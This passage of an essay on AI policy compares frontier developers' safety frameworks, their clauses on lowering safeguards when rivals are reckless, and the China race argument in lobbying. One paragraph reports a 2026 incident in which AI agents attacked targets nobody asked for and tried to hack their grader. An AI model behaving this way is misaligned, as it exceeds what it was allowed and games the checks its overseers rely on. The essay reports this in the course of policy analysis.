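OpenAI would then have to estimate how much risk loosening its own safeguards would add. It might find that its filters block legitimate biologists from answers that the Chinese model gives to everyone. Relaxing those filters somewhat might add very little risk. Removing all its protections would be much harder to justify, because OpenAI's products have a huge number of users and are far easier to use than a large model that people have to run themselves.

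Finally, OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the Chinese company. The second condition is very easy to meet if the Chinese model is open-weight, because such a model has no monitoring and almost any monitoring by OpenAI would be more protective. The promise to remain more protective is therefore weakest against free Chinese models, the kind OpenAI had warned the White House about.

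There are several things that the clause would not permit:

- OpenAI could not loosen its cybersecurity safeguards, because the adjustment covers only the capability area in which the rival crossed the threshold.
- It could not act because a Chinese model was about to reach High. The model has to be there already.
- It could not treat a Critical model of its own as if it were High because the Chinese model was High. OpenAI's model would add a new kind of danger, which fails the first condition.
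- It could not cite lost customers or a shrinking lead. Neither is among the grounds for an adjustment.

DeepSeek's R1 almost certainly could not have triggered the clause. Lehane rated it no higher than several American models, and OpenAI thought its own best models were still too weak to pose severe risks. So in spring 2025, OpenAI was citing Chinese progress to argue for limits on state laws when that progress gave it no reason to change anything under its own framework.

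The outcome is less clear if the Chinese model is Critical. The clause covers Critical systems, but it refers to lowering "the level of safeguards", and OpenAI's rule at Critical is to stop until it has specified what the safeguards should be. A lower standard might be quicker to specify, so the clause could shorten the halt. I don't think it cancels the halt, but OpenAI did not address this.

### Reactions to the clause

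In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that safety and security experts disagreed about the update. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and for defining risks more clearly. Others objected to the competitor clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that none of its safety promises are permanent.

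OpenAI had anticipated the charge and wrote that it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In theory, if two companies both follow such a rule and agree on how to measure safeguards, they can't keep undercutting each other, because each has to stay more protective than the other. But the rule only requires OpenAI to be more protective than the least careful developer, so if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could fall a long way. The main remaining limit would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

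In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI and a rival could each claim the other was the reckless one. He wanted a trusted third party to check that OpenAI was taking every precaution the rival took and more, and that its model was no more capable than the rival's. He also wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain what that company had done wrong.

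Mowshowitz partly approved of the clause, though. He thought it would create good incentives if everyone could agree on what counts as dangerous. A reckless company would gain less from going first, since others could follow, and OpenAI would be drawing public attention to that company's behaviour. He mainly worried that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when it did not apply, especially when the competitor was well behind. He gave Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as examples of companies whose recklessness would not be a good reason for OpenAI to be reckless too.

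*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is similarly mixed. It calls the section on marginal risk good but expresses no trust that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. It adds that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which is better than hiding it.

Goldman and Kahn described the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is broadly right but omits the conditions. They also reported that OpenAI would now release High models with safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Mowshowitz didn't see this as a real change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

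The critics have a stronger case about enforcement than about the wording. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the advisory group, and the company can rewrite the whole framework. But that also means the clause gave OpenAI no new freedom. Without it, the company could still have lowered its safeguards by publishing a new version, and it would not have promised to keep them stronger than the rival's.

### Anthropic's footnote

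Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed competitors in a footnote. The footnote appears in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and word for word in version 2.2 of 14 May. The changelog does not list it among the main changes from the October 2024 version, so it was probably already in the policy when Anthropic wrote to the White House.

As written, the rest of Anthropic's policy was strict. If a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, it would first look for equally effective temporary measures. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was theft. It would also pause training on any model of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

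The footnote covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI used the same marginal-risk reasoning.

Anthropic's version is looser in some respects. The company did not promise to stay more protective than the rival or to confirm the facts rigorously. It could also act before the rival had crossed the threshold, which weakens the argument that it would add only a small risk. If the rival's dangerous model does not exist yet, Anthropic's would be the first. Of the competitor clauses in these frameworks, this one comes closest to letting a company respond to a rival that is catching up, though the rival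 must also be dangerously careless.

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy, which requires approval from Anthropic's board and publication before a change takes effect, and this suggests Anthropic could not lower its safeguards without making the change public.

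Anthropic promised to ask for more American regulation if competition undermined its own rules, which is almost the reverse of the race argument. The promise is consistent with the company's March submission. Its weakness is that American regulation would not bind a careless developer in China, although it could stop American companies from becoming more careless in response.

Anthropic also wanted other companies to adopt similar frameworks and regulators to learn from them, and described its approach as "exportable". There is some evidence that this happened. OpenAI noted that two of the reports it introduced in April 2025, on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, paralleled Anthropic's. OpenAI also took some of its criteria for which risks to track from Meta. Copying a document is much easier than copying a pause, but these examples show that companies can respond to a competitor's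 restraint in ways other than trying to overtake it.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose contents page lists an appendix on competitors.

### Google DeepMind's two versions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the broadest reservation. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This applies if other developers lack similar protections, even if none of them has released anything dangerous. Google DeepMind set no conditions on what it might do in response.

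Google DeepMind explained that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. This is most plausible for security. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one protects its weights poorly, thieves can steal from that one. For models that could fully automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommended the second-highest of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, and insisted that the whole field had to adopt it. It acknowledged that security this strict might have "substantial innovation costs".

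The framework's promise was also fairly tentative. When a model showed signs of reaching a dangerous capability and the available safeguards looked insufficient, the response "may involve" pausing its release or further development.

This is somewhat at odds with Google's lobbying. If safeguards work only when everyone adopts them, a law that applies to everyone is an obvious solution. But Google asked the White House for voluntary standards and opposed regulatory checkpoints on model development. The best defence of Google's position is probably that no American law can cover the whole field, because it includes Chinese companies. That would also be a reason to want international agreement, and Google did ask for countries to agree on risk thresholds.

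Google DeepMind dropped the "may depend" wording in September. It still wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them too, and it kept this passage in the 2026 version. But it also made rivals a more specific factor in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

For models that people could misuse, the developer would now consider what other publicly available models can do and how well they are protected. It reasoned that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It might also accept a lower level of security than it recommends, if that level matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, in contrast, has to be more protective than the rival. If the rival's weights are free to download, the rival has no security level to match.

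Google DeepMind made a smaller change to its example of when it might lower its security recommendation. In February, the example was that other widely available models had similar capabilities and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, it was enough that similar models had weaker security, whether or not they had caused harm.

In September, Google DeepMind gave up a vague right to abandon its protocols and made competitors part of its ordinary risk assessment instead, so it would be misleading to call the change a simple tightening. It did not promise to announce when a rival's model had affected a decision. It did limit the change in one way, by leaving other companies' models off its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards on models that accelerate AI research.

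### Meta's thresholds

Meta's framework sorts models into three risk levels (Meta, 2025). Meta would stop developing a Critical model if it could not reduce the risk, would not release a High one, and could release a Moderate one. A model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, such as a fully automated cyberattack on a well-protected company. A model is High if it would help significantly with such a scenario but not make it possible.

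These sections contain no separate competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" may have much the same effect. If a Chinese open-weight model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable it. Meta also considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources. OpenAI's similar criterion gives 2021 as an example baseline and excludes frontier AI from the comparison. The text of Meta's criterion does neither, so other developers' models could become part of the baseline as they appear.

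On this reading, a rival can change the classification of Meta's model without Meta having to lower a safeguard or acknowledge anything. The other frameworks' thresholds depend less on what rivals do. Anthropic, for instance, keeps the baseline for its weapons tests fixed at 2023, partly to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. In a later framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which makes the loophole much smaller.

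Meta also compares each planned model with similar ones from other companies, and considers the safeguards on existing models of that class when it chooses its own. A careful competitor could therefore raise Meta's standards, but the comparison is likely to lower them if most of the similar models are open and lightly protected.

Meta's announcement of its framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), called open-sourcing AI "essential for cementing America's position as a leader" in innovation, economic growth and national security, and argued that a balanced approach to assessing risk would help keep American AI competitive. The framework's sections on governance and thresholds do not mention American leadership.

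Of the frameworks, Meta's came closest to applying the race argument to a company's own rules. Meta gave the public American competitiveness as one reason its safety policy should not be too restrictive, and it was not asking the government for anything. It did not say that it would release a dangerous model to stay ahead.

### Did any of them name China?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not name China in these frameworks, and neither did Meta in its sections on governance and thresholds. OpenAI referred to "another frontier AI model developer", Anthropic to "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem", and Google DeepMind to relevant organisations across the field. An American company could trigger any of these passages as easily as a Chinese one.

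| Framework | What a rival does | What the developer may do | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but stay more protective than the rival | Yes |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Deploys a model over a threshold | Count it as baseline risk | No specific duty |
| Anthropic, 2.1 and 2.2 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Yes, and press for US regulation |
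| Google DeepMind, February | Does not adopt similar protocols | Possibly not adopt its own | No specific duty |
| Google DeepMind, September | Offers a similar model with weaker protections | Treat its own release as less risky | No specific duty |
| Meta | Already enables the same attack (on one reading) | Classify its model below Critical | No specific duty |

The frameworks' neutral wording makes sense if the companies were thinking about danger, since a biological weapon is equally deadly whichever country's model helped to make it. This wording is harder to reconcile with the idea that China presents a special reason to avoid restraint. However, these are technical documents for an international audience, and a company might leave China out for diplomatic reasons.

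The differences in the last column also affect whether outsiders could tell that a company had relied on a rival's behaviour. If OpenAI used section 4.3 or Anthropic used its footnote, there should be a public statement. If OpenAI gave weight to a competitor's model under section 4.2, or Google DeepMind did so in a risk assessment, the decision could look like any other finding that a model was safe enough to release.

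## If the race argument holds against regulation, does it hold against self-imposed rules?

The race argument depends little on whether the law requires a safety measure. A developer that rejects a state's safety tests because of China, but keeps its own tests, needs to explain how the two differ.

### The premises

Without the details about state bills, copyright and open models, the argument goes roughly like this:

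1. A restraint costs American AI developers time or money.
2. Chinese developers don't have to follow it.
3. So it reduces America's lead over China.
4. Losing that part of the lead would do more harm than the restraint prevents.
5. So the United States should avoid the restraint.

The first premise applies to laws and frameworks alike. Two months of testing delays a model by two months, whether a law or the company's own framework requires it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* doubts that safety rules slow companies down much, and cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato of research on environmental regulation, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. Pollution rules for factories are only a rough guide to the effects of testing AI models. But even if the comparison holds, it would only show that neither laws nor frameworks slow companies down much.

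The second premise is more true of a framework than of a law. A California law would bind every American company that does business in the state, and in principle Chinese ones too, while OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI. So a company that objects to a law because its Chinese competitors can ignore it has even more reason to object to its own framework, which its American competitors can ignore as well.

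This premise also leaves out China's own rules. Under measures from 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that regulators dropped blanket licensing from the draft, and attributes this to a desire to avoid slowing the industry. Although the Chinese rules have at least as much to do with political control as with safety, American restraints should be compared with them rather than with an absence of rules.

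Most critics attack the fourth premise, and their objection, too, applies equally to regulation and self-imposed rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI don't last long enough to be worth the sacrifice. Its main evidence is Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On a popular leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, though this probably exaggerates the convergence, since strong models were all nearing the maximum score.

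OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It argued that America's lead is so small that the country must not lose any of it. Who is right depends on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. If it does, a few months could matter enormously, but otherwise a country that skips two months of testing gains only those two months.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race could go badly in three ways. The United States could lose it. It could start a war, for example because one side fears the other will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Or people could lose control of the AI systems they were racing to build. The race argument counts only the first of these. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. Their objection to the race argument applies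 whether that argument is used against a law or a company's own policy.

The argument also assumes that an American victory would go well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asserts without really arguing that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job.

### What only a law adds

There are differences between a law and a framework, though none of them involves China directly.

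One difference is that states can pass incompatible laws, while a company's own framework is unlikely to conflict with itself. Google and Meta both complained about fragmented state rules. *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), from Alliance for the Future, a group that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, also warned of "50 different legal standards". But a single federal law would solve this problem as well as having no law. Fragmentation is therefore a reason for federal preemption, but it doesn't favour voluntary rules over binding ones.

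A law can also bring lawsuits and fines, whereas a company that breaks its own framework mostly risks embarrassment. But a company that publishes a promise and quietly breaks it may have misled its customers, and federal law already prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, as Hedger (2025) pointed out in a submission for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Liability can itself cause delays, because a company that fears a lawsuit may keep testing and documenting long after its engineers are satisfied.

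Finally, a law is hard to repeal. A company can rewrite its own framework, while Congress could take years to correct a badly chosen threshold, and may never do so. This is probably the best reason to prefer frameworks, because the useful tests change every few months. But a company can use the same freedom to drop a good safeguard once it becomes expensive. Businesses also don't always want flexibility. Hedger asked for "regulatory stability and certainty" because sudden changes in policy discourage investment, and a statute provides more of both than a policy each company can rewrite.

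For these reasons, a legal restraint may slow a developer more than a voluntary one with the same content. If so, the race argument implies that a government should be more reluctant to impose a safeguard than a company should be to adopt it. But this is a difference of degree, because the voluntary safeguard would also slow the developer. For example, a law might cause a delay of three months and a framework a delay of two.

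### A worked example

Who is under the restraint matters most for the third premise, that a restraint reduces America's lead. The figures in this example are invented.

Two American firms, A and B, are level with each other and six months ahead of a Chinese rival. A new safeguard would delay any firm that adopts it by two months.

Suppose two American AI developers, A and B, are level with each other and six months ahead of China, and a safeguard would delay any firm that adopts it by two months. If only A adopts it, A falls two months behind B, but America stays six months ahead because B carries on. If both adopt it, they stay level and America's lead falls to four months, whether a law requires the safeguard or both firms put it in their own frameworks and keep to them.

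Now suppose A starts three months ahead of B, and the Chinese rival is still six months behind A. If A adopts the safeguard alone, it stays a month ahead of B, but America's lead falls to four months because no other American firm is close enough to take A's place. A law would also reduce the lead to four months. If only B adopts the safeguard, it falls five months behind A, and America's lead doesn't change.

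| Starting position | Who adopts the safeguard | America's lead over China | Firm A compared with firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Neither | 6 months | Level |
| Level | A only | 6 months | 2 months behind |
| Level | Both | 4 months | Level |
| A ahead by 3 months | Neither | 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| A ahead by 3 months | A only | 4 months | 1 month ahead |
| A ahead by 3 months | B only | 6 months | 5 months ahead |
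| A ahead by 3 months | Both | 4 months | 3 months ahead |

In general, when the leading firm restrains itself, America's lead shrinks by the length of the delay or by the firm's margin over its closest American rival, whichever is smaller. A law that binds every American firm reduces the lead by the full delay, so it has a larger effect than the leader's own restraint only when the delay is longer than that margin. For example, if the safeguard took five months and A started three months ahead of its closest American rival, A's restraint would shorten America's lead by three months and a law would shorten it by five.

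When American firms are close together in the race, a developer that mainly worries about China should prefer its own safety framework to a law. A law could reduce the country's lead, but if one firm holds back alone, the others can keep the country ahead. A developer that mainly worries about the other American firms should prefer a law, because then it doesn't fall behind them by being careful.

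A developer with a comfortable domestic lead, however, has no reason based on competition with China to prefer its own two-month safeguard in the example to a law requiring the same thing, since either would delay the country by two months. The law would also protect its lead over its domestic competitors.

Some of what developers said in late 2026 fits the worry about domestic rivals. Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Reuters, as cited in a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore proposing a delay about four to six times as long if its competitors had to accept it too.

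OpenAI made a similar point that week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, but did not mention government involvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch's coverage.

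Without the government, somebody has to persuade every firm to join. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult this is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes the Chinese firm works entirely alone, so it may overstate how much restraint would shrink America's lead. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through loopholes in export controls and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A firm that depends on distillation can't copy a model before it is available. If both American firms released their models two months later, a Chinese firm that only copied would also be up to two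 months later, and America's lead would stay near six months. A Chinese firm that did all its own research would gain the full two months. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, and Anthropic has an interest in stressing the copying because it wants tighter export controls.

The strength of the race argument also depends on the safeguard. Delaying a release doesn't necessarily reduce a developer's technical lead, and security against theft could even increase its lead over China. It would therefore be odd for a developer to oppose a law requiring better security on the grounds that the law would help China.

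However, B might adopt A's safeguard too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers and their competitors copy them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If B copies A's safeguard, A is no longer at a disadvantage domestically, but America's lead falls to four months, just as it would under a law. So the more successfully a company spreads its voluntary rules, the less it can defend them on the grounds that they bind nobody else.

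### The law-only reading

The positions OpenAI and Google took in March 2025 come closest to this reading. Both companies wanted relief from state laws and favoured voluntary arrangements with the government, and neither suggested that its own framework helped China.

NetChoice's submission makes a similar distinction. Hedger agreed with Trump that competition from China had created "an emergency" and called for "permissionless innovation", meaning that companies may try new things by default and the government deals with problems if they appear. But NetChoice also has a model privacy bill, which would override state privacy laws and let companies demonstrate compliance through approved self-regulatory guidelines. The bill isn't about dangerous AI models, but it shows how a trade group can oppose one set of rules and recommend another that gives the industry more control.

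There is a decent argument for distinguishing regulation from self-imposed rules. Hedger made an exception to permissionless innovation where there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. A safety framework is one way to find out whether such a case exists. The company runs the tests, knows its own model best, and can change a method that turns out to be bad. If the tests find nothing, little time has been wasted. On this view, lawmakers would be guessing at the risk in advance and would find it hard to correct mistakes.

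The worked example provides another defence of applying the race argument only to law. When two firms are level, the country keeps its full lead if one restrains itself, but loses some of it if the government restrains both. This is the only defence that depends on competition with China.

But this defence requires a company to be content for its American competitors to overtake it, and to oppose a law that would stop them, because their freedom keeps America ahead. That position is coherent, but surprising for a company with investors. The defence also fails once every leading developer has promised to halt development under similar conditions. If they all reached the same threshold and kept their promises, the country would lose as much time as it would under a law requiring the same halts.

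Somebody could also defend the distinction by saying that a company may give up its own lead, but the government has no right to take it away. That may be reasonable, but anyone who says it has given up the race argument, which is that the whole country depends on the lead. If that is true, a slowdown at OpenAI would endanger Americans whether the company chose it or the government required it.

A company can sincerely oppose a law because of China and still keep its own framework if it expects only the law to slow it down. OpenAI's position in April 2025 was consistent in this way, but only because its promise to halt was not yet slowing it down much.

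### The any-restraint reading

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, give reasons that would naturally count against self-imposed rules too. Alliance for the Future compared the United States with Japan, which largely renounced Western technology in 1603 and was powerless when an American squadron arrived in 1853. It argued that America's survival as a great power depends on staying at the cutting edge. If so, a pause by a leading developer would endanger the country equally whether a law or the developer's own framework required it.

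Still, the group's demands were for the government to leave developers alone. It wanted preemption, punishment for people who misuse AI instead of rules on the models, and voluntary partnerships with other countries instead of "binding accords". It also accused companies of promoting fears about safety to restrict their competitors, so it is unlikely to approve of their frameworks, but it did not demand that developers drop their own rules.

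The reading follows almost automatically if AI can't do catastrophic harm, because every safeguard is then a burden with no benefit. Alliance for the Future believed something close to this, and claimed that safety researchers' papers consist largely of "rigged experiments". That position has become harder to maintain. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident did little damage, but it was not a contrived laboratory result.

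Amodei partly accepts the reading that the race argument counts against any restraint. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries who do not share America's values. In November 2026, he again rejected stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason applies to a company's voluntary stop as much as to a legal one. But Amodei also wants developers to slow down, through both law and voluntary steps.

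On this view, a country can give up part of its lead for safety. With a six-month lead, it can adopt a safeguard that takes two months and still be ahead, but it can't halt for ten. Anthropic's support for chip controls fits this view, since a longer lead would leave more time for caution. The position is consistent because competition with China limits how much restraint is acceptable, and the limit is the same whether the restraint comes from a law or a promise. It depends on having a lead, though. Anthropic thinks a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back, whereas *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model using restricted chips.

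Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the United States' lead. In the worked example, a two-month slowdown leaves the United States ahead, but by less. It would keep its full lead only if Chinese developers also slowed down or depended heavily on copying.

By late 2026, it was hard to find a leading developer that fully accepted the view that the race argument counts against any restraint, including self-imposed rules. OpenAI, for example, said that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people take the stakes seriously (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

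### The tactical reading

Scholars who study how companies talk about China often suspect it is a lobbying device. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and others, traces the practice to 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

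The China-race argument has varied much less than the requests it is used to support. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In the Senate in 2018, Zuckerberg used the argument to resist limits on technologies like facial recognition. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Hedger cited the AI race in asking the government to settle its antitrust cases against large technology companies and relax its reporting rules for mergers.

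This is good evidence that companies use the argument because it works, but weaker evidence that they don't believe it. People naturally mention their sincere beliefs when doing so is useful, and Transformer accepts that some people making the argument are true believers with legitimate concerns. The companies' motive also doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, although the article criticises that funder's network for promoting the race under Biden.

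Some of these scholars go further and doubt that the two countries are racing to AGI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, and that the race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same claim. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state effort would probably require.

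If they are right, the developers should be lobbying for federal regulation instead of against it. A company whose real competitors are American has most to fear from being careful alone, and a federal law that bound all of them would remove that fear.

A reasonable reply is that a country can catch up without racing. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and DeepSeek produced R1 without a state-run Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders could also change their minds. So evidence about what they want today weakens the claim that America must win no matter what, but it does not show that America could delay without affecting its lead.

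### What each reading predicts

A fair test of a developer's consistency would change who imposes the restraint and keep everything else the same. Suppose Congress took a developer's own framework, made it binding on every American developer, overrode state laws on the subject, ruled out private lawsuits, and let the statute expire after two years. This would mostly remove the objections about conflicting rules, liability and difficulty of repeal. The developer would also have already promised to accept the delay. The main remaining objection involving China would be that the statute also slows down the developer's American competitors.

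No such statute was on offer in March 2025, but the readings predict different reactions to federal rules that come close to it.

| Reading | What developers do to their frameworks | What they say about federal rules that bind all American firms equally |
|---|---|---|
| Law-only | Keep expensive safeguards even as China catches up | Oppose rules that cost more than the frameworks, and explain the extra cost; tolerate rules that copy them |
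| Any-restraint | Drop halts and loosen safeguards as China catches up, whether or not Chinese models are dangerous | Oppose them because of China, even if they copy the frameworks |
| Tactical | Change them for business reasons, whatever China is doing | Support or oppose them according to the effect on their own business, and mention China when it helps |

A developer's reason for changing its framework is therefore more informative than the change itself. If it lowers its safeguards because an equally dangerous Chinese model is already free to download, the change fits the marginal-risk reasoning in its competitor clause and is little evidence that it accepts the race argument. But it is applying the race argument to itself if it lowers them because a harmless Chinese model is nearly as good as its own.

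Changes to a safety framework that follow an American competitor's release are harder to interpret. A developer could make them because it uses the race argument only as a tactic, or because it sincerely fears being the only careful company. Its position on federal rules helps distinguish these motives. A developer with the sincere fear should want rules that bind everyone, even if they would slow it down, while a tactical one should want rules that mostly burden others.

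Anthropic's critics would say it belongs in the second group. When Amodei asked in June 2026 for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, Axios expected new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Whether the accusation is fair depends on how much the rules would burden Anthropic compared with smaller competitors. A waiting period that applies to every frontier developer would slow Anthropic's research, while Anthropic could afford expensive paperwork more easily than a start-up could.

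Under both the law-only and tactical readings, a company can warn the government about China, oppose a state law and leave its own promises in place. The two readings can be told apart only when keeping one of those promises would make the company give up something valuable, such as a release date or several weeks of training.

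## What did developers lobby for later, and are the frameworks still voluntary?

Developers kept lobbying after March 2025, so we can compare more of what they told governments with what they had promised to do themselves. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so having one is now weaker evidence of what a company believes.

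### Altman's testimony and the ten-year ban

On 8 May 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful models. He also said OpenAI could hardly comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for a single light-touch federal framework. Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate panel that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

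OpenAI's own framework also requires approval before a release, but from OpenAI's leadership. Altman was therefore objecting to the government making the decision. He didn't explain why an external review would reduce America's lead more than an internal one, though an obvious answer is that a company can review its own model faster.

Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter there, argued that the ban would help America stay ahead of China. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

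Dario Amodei also opposed the ban, in a New York Times article on 5 June. He sympathised with the worry that inconsistent state laws could make it harder to compete with China, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did this, but that their incentives might change as models became more powerful. He suggested that the federal standard, once adopted, could override state laws.

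The ban is a better test of the companies' positions than the preemption they asked for in March, because Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws. A company that supported the ban was willing to risk having no binding rules for years, even rules that copied its own framework. But the ban covered far more than frontier models, so Amazon, for example, might have supported it because of state laws on hiring software. A company could also have supported it because it expected a federal law to follow.

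### The California and New York laws

In 2025 California's legislature tried again with Senate Bill 53, a much narrower bill than SB 1047. It required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but did not create a new regulator to approve models.

Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom on behalf of OpenAI on 12 August. He again presented AI as a contest between American-led democratic AI and Chinese autocratic AI, and asked Newsom to imagine how the Space Race would have gone if state regulations had held back California's aerospace companies. OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or agreed to safety testing with the federal government.

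This request is hard to reconcile with the race argument. OpenAI had already agreed to follow the European code, which is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. If a developer already follows the code, a similar Californian law adds only duplicate work, and OpenAI did not show that there would be enough of it to matter in a race with China. The letter makes more sense as an objection to additional and possibly conflicting rules than to binding rules in general.

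Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that powerful AI would be developed before Washington agreed on one. It also argued that without the bill's common rules, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. That is the argument one would expect from a company worried mainly about its American rivals.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. OpenAI then said it was pleased that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law a positive step. These statements show that both companies could accept a law that largely required what they were already doing, but they are weak evidence that the companies wanted it, since neither had supported the bill beforehand.

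New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025. That version went beyond disclosure and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill if legislators rewrote it to resemble SB 53, and they removed the prohibition. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it and asked for a federal law.

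In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The essay does not mention Anthropic's early hesitation about the RAISE Act, which its co-founder Jack Clark criticised in June 2025 as too broad and possibly risky for smaller companies. Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency laws in this period because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He reports that Anthropic had the same trouble with its own framework. When it fixed a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that turned out not to matter could take up 95% of its compliance work.

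### OpenAI's request in October 2025

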